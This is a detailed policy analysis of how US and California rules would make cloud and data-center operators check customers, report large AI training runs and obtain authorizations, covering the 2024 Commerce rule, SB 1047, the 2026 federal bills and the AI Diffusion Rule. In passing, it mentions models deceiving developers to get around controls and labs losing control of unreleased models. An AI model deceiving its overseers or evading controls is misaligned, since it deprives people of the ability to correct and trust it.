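Egan and Heim would rely on penalties, spot checks and rewards for whistleblowers to make providers comply, and do not propose an operator license. Heim and colleagues mention licensing in a single sentence, writing that "there may also be a role" for licensing compute providers, as governments license the operators of critical infrastructure. They describe their paper as a conceptual model meant to start a debate, and they leave open whether providers should accept these roles.

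Microsoft used the same comparison with critical infrastructure but made the license a central part of its proposal.

| Subject | Microsoft, May 2023 | Egan and Heim | Heim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator license | Required | Not proposed | Possible |
| Customers to identify | Mainly users of finished models, in certain cases | Anyone above the compute threshold | Foreign and domestic developers of frontier models |
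| Reports to the government | "One possible approach" for large uses of compute | Customers who match a high-risk profile | Suspected violations, and possibly all large runs |
| Grounds for refusal | Not specified | Failed checks, the Entity List or an order from the regulator | Also a missing notice or approval, once the law requires one |

Microsoft was firm that operators should need a license but vague about what a licensed operator should do when a customer breaks the rules. The academics worked out the checks and left the license optional, so their scheme could operate without one if Congress gave a regulator power to fine providers. A license would give the regulator a stronger penalty, but providers would still need the missing rules on whom to refuse.

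## The 2024 US rule proposed for foreign customers of cloud companies

The US government had already drafted identity checks for the foreign customers of cloud companies when Egan and Heim published their scheme in October 2023. The Commerce Department proposed these checks in January 2024, along with a duty to report foreign customers who train large AI models. The rule never took effect, but Commerce specified the duties in much more detail than Microsoft or the academics had.

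### From hacking to AI training

The rule began as a measure against hackers. On 19 January 2021, the day before he left office, President Trump issued Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to propose that companies renting out servers, storage and networks check their customers' identities. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), foreign hackers had used rented American servers for theft, espionage and attacks on critical infrastructure, and could quickly move to new ones. Some rented through foreign resellers, which buy American cloud services and sell them on, often without keeping track of who their customers are.

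President Biden kept the order, but Commerce missed a 180-day deadline for acting on it. It then asked for public comment in the Federal Register (2021), the government's official journal, and received 21 replies. According to Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that follows security regulation, the draft rule went to the White House in August 2023. Officials there approved it on 19 January 2024, three years to the day after Trump's order.

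During that review, on 30 October 2023, Biden issued Executive Order 14110, his broad order on AI. He directed Commerce to require cloud providers to report foreign customers who train large models that could help with hacking, and to ensure that their foreign resellers verify customers' identities. Commerce added both requirements to the draft and published it on 29 January 2024.

The two orders dealt with very different customers. Order 13984 called for checks on foreign accounts of any size because a hacker may need only one cheap server for a few days. A frontier training run needs tens of thousands of chips, so Egan and Heim had proposed checking only the largest users. The 2024 rule combined the two aims and would therefore have required identity checks on many customers who had nothing to do with advanced AI.

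### Identity checks on foreign accounts

AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the proposed text in *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024). Each American cloud provider would need a written "customer identification program" suited to its size and risks. The requirement would cover free trials as well as paid accounts.

If a start-up incorporated in Norway asked an American cloud company for 40,000 H100 chips, the provider would first have to check whether the start-up and all its beneficial owners were "US persons." The term covers American citizens, permanent residents, companies organized under American law and anyone located in the United States.

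The Norwegian start-up is foreign, so before opening the account the provider would collect:

- its name, its main place of business and the country whose law it is organized under
- the names of its beneficial owners, with the same kind of information about any who are foreign
- its means and source of payment
- an email address, a telephone number and the locations from which it will use the service

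The provider would also log the IP addresses from which the start-up used or managed the account. It would not have to collect national identity numbers. Egan and Heim had wanted this requirement, but the Bureau of Industry and Security considered the numbers unnecessary and too burdensome to verify.

The provider would then check this information, using documents or other evidence, until it had a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. If it could not form that belief, it would follow its own written procedures on when to refuse an account, restrict it, monitor it more closely or close it. It would keep the records for at least two years after the account was closed or last used.

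A provider could avoid the identity checks by persuading the Secretary of Commerce that it had a sound program for detecting and deterring abuse. It would still have to report training runs.

Some commenters on the 2021 notice doubted that identity checks would stop competent hackers, who know how to avoid them. ITIF supported the goal in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) but also expected the proposed measures to be ineffective. This doubt applies less to the Norwegian start-up, which would have to negotiate such a large order with the provider's staff.

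### Foreign resellers and annual certification

The start-up might instead rent its chips from a Swedish reseller of the American company's services. The American company would then have to make sure that the reseller ran its own identification program, and give Commerce a copy of the program within ten days of a request. If the American company knew that the reseller had not fixed a failing program, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

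The law firm DWT points out that the government could not directly enforce the identity rules against foreign resellers. It would rely on American providers to supervise those resellers and threaten to cut them off. Resellers based in the United States would count as providers and answer directly to the Commerce Department.

A provider's foreign subsidiaries would not count as American providers, because the rule defined the term by where a company is organized. If a Swedish subsidiary owned and ran a data center in Sweden, the start-up could perhaps have rented chips there without a check under the rule. If the subsidiary resold its parent's services, the reseller duties would presumably apply.

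Providers would also certify their programs to Commerce every year. The certification would include the number of customers, a list of foreign resellers, the number of foreign accounts still unverified and the date each of those accounts would be shut off. Providers would have to describe the tools they used to detect hacking and large training runs. Commerce could inspect the written program, request an audit and recommend changes.

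### Reporting a foreign training run

A provider would have to file a report whenever it had "knowledge" of a transaction that results, or could result, in a foreign person training a large AI model capable of aiding malicious cyber activity. Such capabilities include finding software vulnerabilities, automating parts of an attack and generating disinformation.

The proposal did not set a compute threshold for such models, so providers had to comment on a reporting duty without knowing how many customers it would cover. Commerce planned to publish the technical conditions separately and update them as the technology changed, without rewriting the rule. It suggested that the conditions might include the compute used in pre-training.

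The term "knowledge" came from export-control law and covers more than certainty. A provider would have knowledge if it was aware of a high probability that a reportable run was happening or would happen. Regulators could infer this awareness if the provider had consciously disregarded facts it knew or deliberately avoided learning more. If the Norwegian start-up described its work as weather forecasting while its chief executive publicly promised a rival to the leading language models, the provider could hardly accept the description without asking questions. But the definition would not by itself require a provider to inspect its customers' software for hidden training runs.

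Suppose Commerce had chosen 10^26 operations as the threshold, the figure in Biden's order. As in the earlier example, the start-up would need about 96 days to reach it. If the start-up declared the plan in its contract, the provider would have 15 days from the transaction to file a report. If the plan started smaller and grew, the 15 days would begin when the provider had reason to believe the model would meet the conditions. A Swedish reseller would report to the American provider within 15 days, and the provider would pass the report to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction.

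The report would identify the start-up and its owners and estimate the number of operations in the training run. It would also give the run's expected start and end dates, the type of chip, the measures protecting the finished model's weights and any serious security breaches in the past four years. Commerce could ask for more information, and the provider would have to supply it within another 15 days.

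Commerce illustrated the duty with examples, two of which show which company must report. In one, an American company invests in a foreign developer and pays partly in credits for its own computing infrastructure. The investor must report if it has reason to believe that the developer will use the credits to train a covered model. The duty would therefore reach some captive providers, as long as the developer was foreign. In the other, an American company trains a model for a foreign client on machines housed in another company's building. The company training the model must report, but the building's owner need not.

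### What Commerce could do about a run

The rule did not require approval from Commerce, so the run could begin as soon as the provider had verified the start-up. If it began on the day of the contract, it could be about 16% complete when the report was due.

Commerce would have to use what the rule called "special measures" to make providers refuse a customer. Under these, the Secretary could prohibit or restrict accounts for a particular foreign person, or for foreign persons in a particular country. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Proposed Rulemaking by US Department of Commerce Introduces New Obligations*, the proposal did not suggest any specific countries.

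These measures were poorly suited to stopping a training run. To restrict a person, the Secretary would need reasonable grounds to conclude that they had a pattern of using American cloud services for hacking, or of offering such services to hackers. A developer with no such record would not meet this test, even if it was training a dangerous model. Restrictions on a country would likewise depend on hacking by people there. Commerce would also have to consult several other departments and weigh the harm to American providers and legitimate business. Providers would not have to act until 180 days after the decision, by which time the start-up's 96-day run would be over.

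After assessing a provider's compliance, Commerce could also decide to review its transactions under an existing program for technology supply chains. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024) notes that this program lets the Secretary prohibit transactions that pose undue risks. But the program is mainly for technology supplied by companies tied to foreign adversaries, so it is doubtful whether Commerce could have used it against a Norwegian customer.

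### Why the rule needed no operator license

Under the proposed rule, American cloud companies would not need the government's permission to operate. A new provider would have to submit its certification form to the Commerce Department before opening an account for any foreign customer, but it would not have to wait for approval. If the department revoked a provider's exemption from the identity checks, the provider would only have to carry them out.

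Commerce could have imposed a civil penalty of up to $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. For an unreported contract worth $100 million, the maximum would have been $200 million. People who broke the rule willfully could have faced up to 20 years in prison. These are serious penalties for a duty to identify and report, and the government could have imposed them without judging in advance which companies were fit to run a data center.

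The rule did not cover domestic customers because both orders directed the Commerce Department to deal with foreign persons, under an emergency law that gives the president power over foreign transactions. If a customer and all its beneficial owners were American, the provider would only have to establish this with reasonable diligence. An American company with a foreign owner holding 25% would need an identity check, whereas a company organized in Delaware by a foreign parent would be a US person. The provider would still have to file a report if it knew that the Delaware company was training a covered model for its parent.

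### Separate reports on large clusters

A separate provision of Biden's order covered American developers and computing clusters, relying on the government's power under the Defense Production Act to collect industrial information. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. This duty applied whether or not the owner had outside customers, so it would cover a company such as Meta that builds clusters for its own use.

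BIS first collected information through a mandatory survey of AI developers on 26 January 2024. In the Federal Register (2024) of 11 September, it proposed turning this into a regular duty. US persons would notify BIS each quarter if they had carried out, or planned within six months, either of two activities:

- a training run of more than 10^26 operations
- the acquisition or development of a cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second and internal connections faster than 300 gigabits per second

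BIS would then send detailed questions, which companies would have to answer within 30 days. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time.

At its theoretical maximum speed, a cluster right at the threshold performs 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days. In practice, clusters run well below that speed. At 34% utilization, the same work takes 10^6 ÷ 0.34, or about 2.9 million seconds, which is 34 days, so the cluster's owner could complete about ten of these runs a year. A 34-day run could begin and end between two quarterly notices, which is one reason to ask for plans six months ahead.

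The proposal did not specify the number format for measuring a cluster's speed. An H100 is about twice as fast in its low-precision format as in 16-bit arithmetic, so the threshold corresponds to roughly 50,000 chips by the first measure and 100,000 by the second. The Norwegian start-up's 40,000 chips fall below the threshold either way, although they could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 96 days. As a foreign company, the start-up would not have to notify BIS of the run itself, and only the cloud rule would clearly have required anyone to report it.

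An American start-up renting the same chips would have had to report its own training run, but its provider would not have had to report it. BIS would therefore have had no independent report to compare with the start-up's. For larger clusters, BIS could at least have compared the list of owners with the list of declared runs and asked what an apparently idle site was doing.

### The status of both proposals in late 2026

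President Trump revoked Order 14110 in January 2025, and Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* calls it "now-repealed." The revocation removed much of the legal basis for the two proposed rules but did not automatically withdraw them.

The revocation of Biden's order affected the cluster proposal most, because BIS had taken its thresholds and its instructions from that order. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) lists the rule as not finalized. BIS could in principle have sent companies another survey under the Defense Production Act, which did not depend on the order, but the order no longer required it to.

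The cloud rule was in a stronger position because its identity checks were based on Trump's own Order 13984, which the revocation left in place, so Commerce could still have finalized them. The duty to report foreign training runs came from Biden's order and would have needed a new basis, such as another executive order under the same emergency law.

As far as is publicly known, Commerce had neither finalized nor withdrawn the cloud rule by early December 2026, so it is formally pending and binds nobody. There is little sign that Commerce intends to revive it. The department's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for fiscal year 2026 lists three main actions for BIS, on AI export controls, copper tariffs and drones. The cloud rule's absence is weak evidence, since the list covers only the most important rules. If Commerce did finalize the rule, providers could expect about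 a year to comply.

In November 2026 the department addressed part of the same problem through export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced restrictions on remote access to advanced chips. Morrison Foerster explain that the restrictions apply to customers if they or their ultimate parent companies have their headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. A Norwegian start-up with no parent company in those countries could still rent 40,000 chips without its provider having to tell the government under either of the 2024 proposals.

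## California's 2024 bill and the later shift to duties on developers

The 2024 federal cloud rule would have required checks only on foreign customers. That August, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required checks on American customers as well. State senator Scott Wiener's bill was mainly about AI developers, but one section would have put duties on the operators of large computing clusters. The governor vetoed it a month later. California and New York have since passed laws that regulate developers but not operators, and the main federal bills of 2026 also concentrate on developers.

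### Which clusters and customers SB 1047 covered

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) defines a computing cluster as a set of machines that can train AI, with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second and internal connections faster than 100 gigabits per second. The computing threshold matches the one in BIS's proposal on large clusters, so it again equals roughly 50,000 or 100,000 H100s, depending on the number format.

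The duties fell on any person who "operates" a cluster. At the Abilene site, that would be Oracle, not the owners of the building. The bill defined a person as an individual, a company or another nongovernmental organization, so government supercomputers were presumably exempt.

The bill required an operator to act when a customer used enough compute to train a "covered model." Until 2027, this meant a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, based on average market prices for cloud computing. A model made by fine-tuning, or further training, a covered model also counted if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would set the compute thresholds, but the cost thresholds would remain.

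If an American start-up carried out the same 96-day run on 40,000 H100s as in the earlier examples, it would use about 93 million chip-hours. The run would pass the $100 million cost test if each chip-hour cost more than about $1.08. As computing became cheaper, some runs of this size would fall below $100 million and drop out of the definition. Biden's threshold, which had no cost test, would still have covered them.

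The provider's duties would also depend on the size of its whole cluster. If it had 100,000 chips and rented 40,000 of them to the start-up, it would have to check the start-up. If it had only 40,000 chips, it would fall below the cutoff and have no duties, even though the start-up could train the same model on them.

### What an operator would have had to do

An analysis by the California Assembly described the operator duties as "know your customer" requirements. Operators would need written policies and procedures to:

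- collect the customer's identity, business purpose, email address, telephone number, and means and source of payment, including details such as account numbers
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model
- retain the IP addresses from which the customer used or managed the service, with the date and time of each access
- keep records of these steps for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request
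- be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or run models

The operator would have to validate the information and assess the customer's intentions again each time the customer used this much compute. The federal rule required providers to keep records for only two years after an account closed, but required them to identify a company's beneficial owners, which SB 1047 did not. To protect privacy, a California operator could ask a corporate customer for company contact details instead of an employee's.

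The bill did not require the operator to act on its assessment. Even if the start-up said that it would train a covered model, the operator did not have to tell the state, ask for evidence of safety measures or refuse the job. The operator's records could still have been useful to the attorney general, who would have had to ask for them. Developers had to send the attorney general a copy of their safety protocol before they began training a covered model, so a large run in the records with no matching protocol would have been suspicious.

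The shutdown duty was similarly incomplete. The bill required operators to be able to cut off a customer, but it did not specify when they should do so or give an official the power to order it. The attorney general could ask a court for an injunction. Developers also needed a shutdown capability, but unlike operators, they had to describe when they would use it and consider whether doing so might disrupt critical infrastructure.

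An operator could have faced a civil penalty of up to $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for each later one and $10 million in total for related violations. For a provider with a $100 million contract, the first penalty would have been at most 0.05% of the contract's value. The federal rule, by contrast, allowed penalties of up to twice the value of a transaction. SB 1047 also set much larger penalties for developers than for operators. If a developer's violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the compute used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation.

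The bill did not require operators to have a license, so the state could not have threatened to revoke one. Operators' duties also concerned only their customers. A company like Meta that trained models on its own cluster would have had duties as a developer, but no outside company would have kept records of its training runs.

### The veto and the state laws that followed

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected to regulating models by their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialized models might prove equally dangerous, and that the bill did not consider whether people would use a system in high-risk settings. He did not object specifically to the duties on cluster operators, but his criticism applies to them indirectly, because the same test of size and cost determined when an operator had to check a customer.

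According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the next round of state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability, partly because SB 1047 had been so controversial. California passed SB 53 in 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December. Neither law places a duty on cluster operators. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, describes these laws and a later one in Illinois as about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

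SB 53 kept several other parts of SB 1047. Another analysis by the California Assembly lists whistleblower protection and a duty on developers to report critical incidents, normally within 15 days. It also lists CalCompute, a plan for a public computing cluster run by the state. SB 53 does not deal with any other clusters.

### The federal bills of 2026

Three proposals for regulating advanced AI were before Congress in early December 2026: a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) finds that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. A separate bill from July deals with emergency shutdowns.

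| Bill | Who has duties | What the government could stop | Duties for data center operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Developers and licensed verifiers | A developer's training or deployment, in an emergency | None in the definitions or the transparency rules |
| MONITOR Act | Developers | The release of a model without approval | None reported |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Developers | The release of a dangerous model; progress beyond set limits | None reported |
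| Emergency shutdown bill | AI companies | The operation of a model, in certain emergencies | Depends on who counts as an AI company |

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the original *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July. The bill defines 22 terms, but not data center, cloud provider or computing cluster. It defines a "frontier developer" as an entity that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, so Oracle would not become one by renting its chips to OpenAI.

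Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit. They would also have to register with the Commerce Department before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model. Registering would require paying a fee and disclosing the company's owners, but the department would not judge whether the company was fit to build the model. An unregistered developer would owe $10,000 a day.

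The July bill would license "independent verification organizations," outside bodies that would assess the very largest developers at least every six months. The government could revoke a license if, for example, the verifier lost its independence from the AI industry or approved models that turned out not to be safe enough. The FRONTIER Act would give these licensed auditors much of the work that Microsoft had wanted licensed data centers to do.

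According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders that suspend or restrict a developer's training or deployment. A compute provider could help enforce such an order by cutting off the developer's access to chips. Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. Hashim and colleagues call the new version the least prescriptive of the three proposals because it contains no binding federal safety standards.

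Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require developers to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues see this as formalizing what the Trump administration already does. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, describes one such case from the summer, when OpenAI first limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a few partners at the government's request and then received permission for a broad launch. Because approval would come at release, a data center operator would have no permit to check when a customer starts training, as with the deployment license that Smith described to the Senate in 2023.

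Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act draft, by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, could also limit how fast a developer's models improve or restrict the "inputs to the development of frontier models." Compute is one of the main inputs. The provisions that Hashim and colleagues describe apply to developers, but if the office limited a developer's compute, the cloud provider's billing data would be an obvious way to check compliance. Most of the draft would take effect only after 18 months.

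*House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that Representative Ted Lieu's shutdown bill followed a cyber incident in July involving an OpenAI model. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). SB 1047 gave the government no such power. But a developer's switch may not work on a stolen copy running on someone else's machines, and then only the operator of those machines could stop it. SB 1047 would probably not have solved this problem either, because its shutdown duty for operators applied only to customers using enough compute to train a covered model, and running a finished model takes far less.

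States may still be able to add duties for operators. According to the policy newsletter Policy Gradients, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. That list does not include customer checks. Hashim and colleagues note that none of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws, so California could probably pass the duties on cluster operators again.

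### Why lawmakers chose developers

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that since OpenAI called for licensing in 2023, a consensus has begun to emerge around safety frameworks that developers write and publish. One reason to put the duties on developers is that they know the most about their models. The July FRONTIER Act would require them to report critical safety incidents, which include the theft of a model's weights, loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. A cloud provider might notice a theft but would be unlikely to notice that a model had deceived its testers. The developer also decides whether to fix a dangerous model, while a provider can only restrict the compute.

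The sponsors also wanted to limit how many companies the bill would affect. Obernolte said it concentrates on "the largest developers and most advanced models," according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). This is a weak argument against operator duties, because those in SB 1047 would also have applied to only a few companies with very large clusters.

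Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, which promotes independent verification, gave a different reason in a statement on Capitol Releases. He argued that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law, so the government should rely on competing verifiers who are accountable for real-world results. This is a better argument against fixed numbers like those in SB 1047, though a regulator could update a compute threshold, as the bill provided.

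### Whether audits can replace checks by compute providers

Rules for developers are hard to enforce if most of the evidence comes from the developers. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and others complained in a letter to Senate leaders that AI companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models (ARI, 2026). They asked for safety standards set by the government and for mandatory, independent audits.

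Auditors can learn much more than a compute provider can. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a verifier could demand unredacted documents and access to staff and systems, and would have to report any material limits on what it could examine. Auditors may also be more independent. The bill would bar a compliance auditor from having a financial interest in the developer, so Microsoft, which has invested in OpenAI, could not audit it. But under a law like SB 1047, Microsoft would keep the records if OpenAI rented Microsoft's chips.

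But an audit begins with a developer that has admitted the law applies to it. A provider's records could reveal a developer that has not admitted this, or that has understated the size of its training run. This matters more for a new company than for OpenAI or Google, whose work is well known.

The July bill's revenue test would make such a company easier to miss. A start-up could spend billions of dollars on training but, with no product to sell, earn less than $50 million. It would have to report serious incidents and publish information about a model when it released one, but it would not need to register, publish a safety framework or hire an auditor. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that an earlier draft from June, the Great American AI Act, would not have counted a company below the revenue limit as a frontier developer at all. Under SB 1047, the start-up's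 revenue would not have mattered, and a provider with a large enough cluster would have had to ask what the start-up was training.

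## The 2025 US rule that authorized data center operators by company

In its last week in office, the Biden administration tried to control which companies could run large AI data centers abroad. BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, on 13 January 2025. It came closer to an operator license than the 2024 cloud rule or SB 1047 did, because a company had to qualify before it could receive large numbers of chips. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying.

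### A license requirement for the whole world

An export license is government permission to send a controlled product to a particular recipient abroad. American law also covers reexports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country. BIS already required licenses for advanced AI chips going to China and some other destinations. The new rule extended this requirement to every country, according to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025).

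BIS would have treated applications differently depending on where the chips were going and where the buyer or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters:

- For the United States' 18 listed partners, including Japan, Norway, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, it would normally approve. Companies with both their headquarters and their data center in these places could usually avoid the license by signing a certificate.
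- For China, Macau and other places under a US arms embargo, it would normally refuse. This also applied to a Chinese company's data center in Norway.
- For the rest of the world, including Poland, India and Brazil, it would normally approve until the country reached a cap, and then refuse.

In the official notice, reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS warns that advanced models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. It also expects large economic and social benefits if "validated entities" use the same models under secure conditions. BIS therefore cared who held the chips and needed a way to validate companies.

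### Universal and national authorization

In October 2024, BIS created a program that let approved foreign data centers receive chips without a new license for each shipment. The Diffusion Rule split the program into two authorizations.

A company could apply for universal authorization if it was headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 partners. A single approval would let it build data centers anywhere except the embargoed places. BIS aimed to decide on complete applications within 30 days. An authorized company would have to notify BIS 180 days before the first chips went to a new site and 60 days before it moved chips between countries.

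National authorization was open to companies from anywhere except the embargoed places, but a company needed a separate one for each country. Applicants from outside the partner countries also needed an arrangement between their government and the United States. BIS required more information from these operators, who would have to list their current and potential customers when they applied and send an updated customer list twice a year. They would also have to show that they could verify that chips had not left the country, for example by measuring how long signals took to reach nearby secure servers.

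The rule also determined which company in a data center project had to qualify. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that the owner of the chips should apply, even if other companies own or guard the building. If a different company operated the chips, it needed its own authorization. If the Abilene project had been built abroad, Oracle would have applied, and the owners of the building might only have had to give written assurances.

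### What an operator had to prove

BIS set detailed security standards for operators, whereas Microsoft's 2023 blueprint had set none. Data centers would have to meet the requirements associated with FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest general security level for cloud services, and an accredited outside assessor would have to confirm this every year. Server rooms could not have windows. Each site needed either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time.

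Some conditions dealt with the theft of AI models. Operators would have to store the weights of the most advanced models on devices that held no other organization's data. They would also have to limit how fast information could leave through any connection to the weights. If someone could extract a whole model through a connection within six months, the operator could offer only a narrow, carefully reviewed interface.

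BIS would also have examined the company operating the data center. The operator could not have ties to military or intelligence bodies in the embargoed places, and it had to remove advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment from its supply chain. It needed a record of respecting human rights or a credible plan for doing so. It also had to report twice a year how many chips it had at each facility, keep its records for five years, and let BIS audit the records and the sites.

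A company that broke these conditions could lose its authorization in one country or worldwide, and BIS could refuse it more chips. The conditions include nothing about switching off the chips it already had, so the penalty would have been strongest against a company that was still expanding.

### How many chips could go where

The rule measured computing capacity in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's top speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 is half as fast on 16-bit numbers as on 8-bit ones, so its TPP is roughly 16,000 either way. This avoids the ambiguity in the earlier cluster thresholds.

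| Route for chips outside the partner countries | Limit, converted to H100s |
|---|---|
| Small orders, no license needed | About 1,700 per company each year |
| Ordinary licenses | About 50,000 per country for 2025 to 2027, or up to twice as many if its government gave assurances |
| National authorization | About 40,000 per company in each country in early 2025, rising to 100,000 by the end of that year and 320,000 in 2027 |
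| Universal authorization | 25% of the company's chips in all these countries together, and 7% in any one of them |

An American company with universal authorization also had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States.

If an American cloud company owned one million H100s, it would have to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could put 250,000 in partner countries such as Norway and Japan, divided as it liked. The remaining 250,000 could go to other countries, with no more than 70,000 in each, so it would need at least four such countries. For example, it might place 70,000 each in India, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, and 40,000 in Poland.

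If the company then wanted 100,000 chips in the Emirates, it would have to increase its total to about 1.43 million to stay within the 7% limit, with at least half of them in the United States. The percentages tied growth abroad to growth at home and gave the largest owners the largest foreign allowances. An Emirati company with national authorization, by contrast, could have held 100,000 chips in the country by the end of 2025, regardless of how many it owned elsewhere.

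Companies without either authorization could still apply for ordinary licenses. But all chips under ordinary licenses counted toward the host country's cap, while chips sent to authorized companies did not. A cluster of 40,000 H100s would have used about four-fifths of Poland's three-year basic allowance. Any company planning several large sites would therefore have had a strong reason to seek authorization and accept the conditions.

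### Limits on training for foreign customers

An authorized company also needed specific permission from BIS to train a controlled model outside the United States and the 18 partners, or to rent out computing power to train one for a customer headquartered outside them. This requirement covered the company's parents and subsidiaries, and apparently its American data centers.

The rule controlled models that were trained with more than 10^26 operations and whose developers did not publish the weights, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains. It exempted models trained with less compute than it would take to match the best published model, so the effective threshold would have risen as published models improved.

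If a Polish start-up asked an authorized provider for 40,000 H100s to train a closed model, the training run would pass 10^26 operations after about 96 days, as in the earlier examples. Unless the exception applied, the provider would have to refuse the job or get permission from BIS, which it would not need for a Norwegian start-up. The provider could still let the Polish company use a finished model, or fine-tune a controlled one with up to 25% of the compute used in its original training. For a model trained with just over 10^26 operations, that limit would be about 24 days on the same chips.

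Some providers without an authorization had a similar duty. Companies in partner countries that received chips without a license signed a certificate that included a promise not to rent the chips to customers from outside those countries for training controlled models.

### When an American provider might need a license

An American cloud company that trained models only in the United States did not have to export any chips, so it might never have sought an authorization. BIS also could not simply call the company's service an export, because it had taken the position in 2009 and 2014 that such services were not exports, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

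BIS therefore controlled the finished model. The rule required a license to send the weights of a controlled model abroad, and BIS would normally refuse one if the recipient had its headquarters outside the partner group. BIS also added a "red flag" to its know-your-customer guidance, which lists warning signs that exporters should investigate.

If an unauthorized provider in Virginia trained a controlled model for the Polish start-up, the red flag would apply. AGORA reproduces the reasoning that weights are digital and easy to send abroad, so there was a substantial risk that the model would leave the country. If it left without a required license, the provider would have "aided and abetted" the violation. The provider should therefore ask whether the customer intended to export the model. If so, it should either apply for a license or tell the customer to get one before exporting.

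This was much weaker than the condition for authorized companies. The provider could begin the run without approval, and the start-up could answer that it would leave the weights in Virginia and serve its users over the internet. The start-up could also have escaped the control by publishing the weights, even though BIS could then not have kept them from anyone.

### The decision not to enforce the rule

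Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, and until January 2026 to meet some security requirements. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind and replace the rule and had told its enforcement staff not to enforce it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, quotes the department's view that the policies were "ill-conceived and counterproductive." Commerce wanted the United States to stay at the forefront of AI innovation and keep its global dominance. Morrison Foerster notes that industry and American allies had protested against the rule. Oracle and Nvidia were among the critics.

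BIS also issued narrower guidance that month. According to *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, it warned that selling chips to a foreign cloud company could require a license if the seller knew the company would use them to train models for Chinese customers. The warning concerned models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. It would not have affected a Polish start-up with a commercial product.

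The announcement did not repeal the rule, which stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another 18 months. BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it on 13 March (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). The law firm Pillsbury wrote that companies had to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance.

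Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked GAO whether the announcement was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. Commerce argued that it was only a first step toward repeal. On 12 May 2026, GAO disagreed because the order to stop enforcement was already final and applied to everyone. It also confirmed that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect.

Less than three weeks later, on 31 May 2026, BIS clarified in guidance that exporters still needed a license to send advanced chips to Chinese companies' data centers in third countries, according to Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits*. That requirement dated from 2023, but the Diffusion Rule had moved it to a different section of the regulations, and some exporters may have assumed that it had lapsed too.

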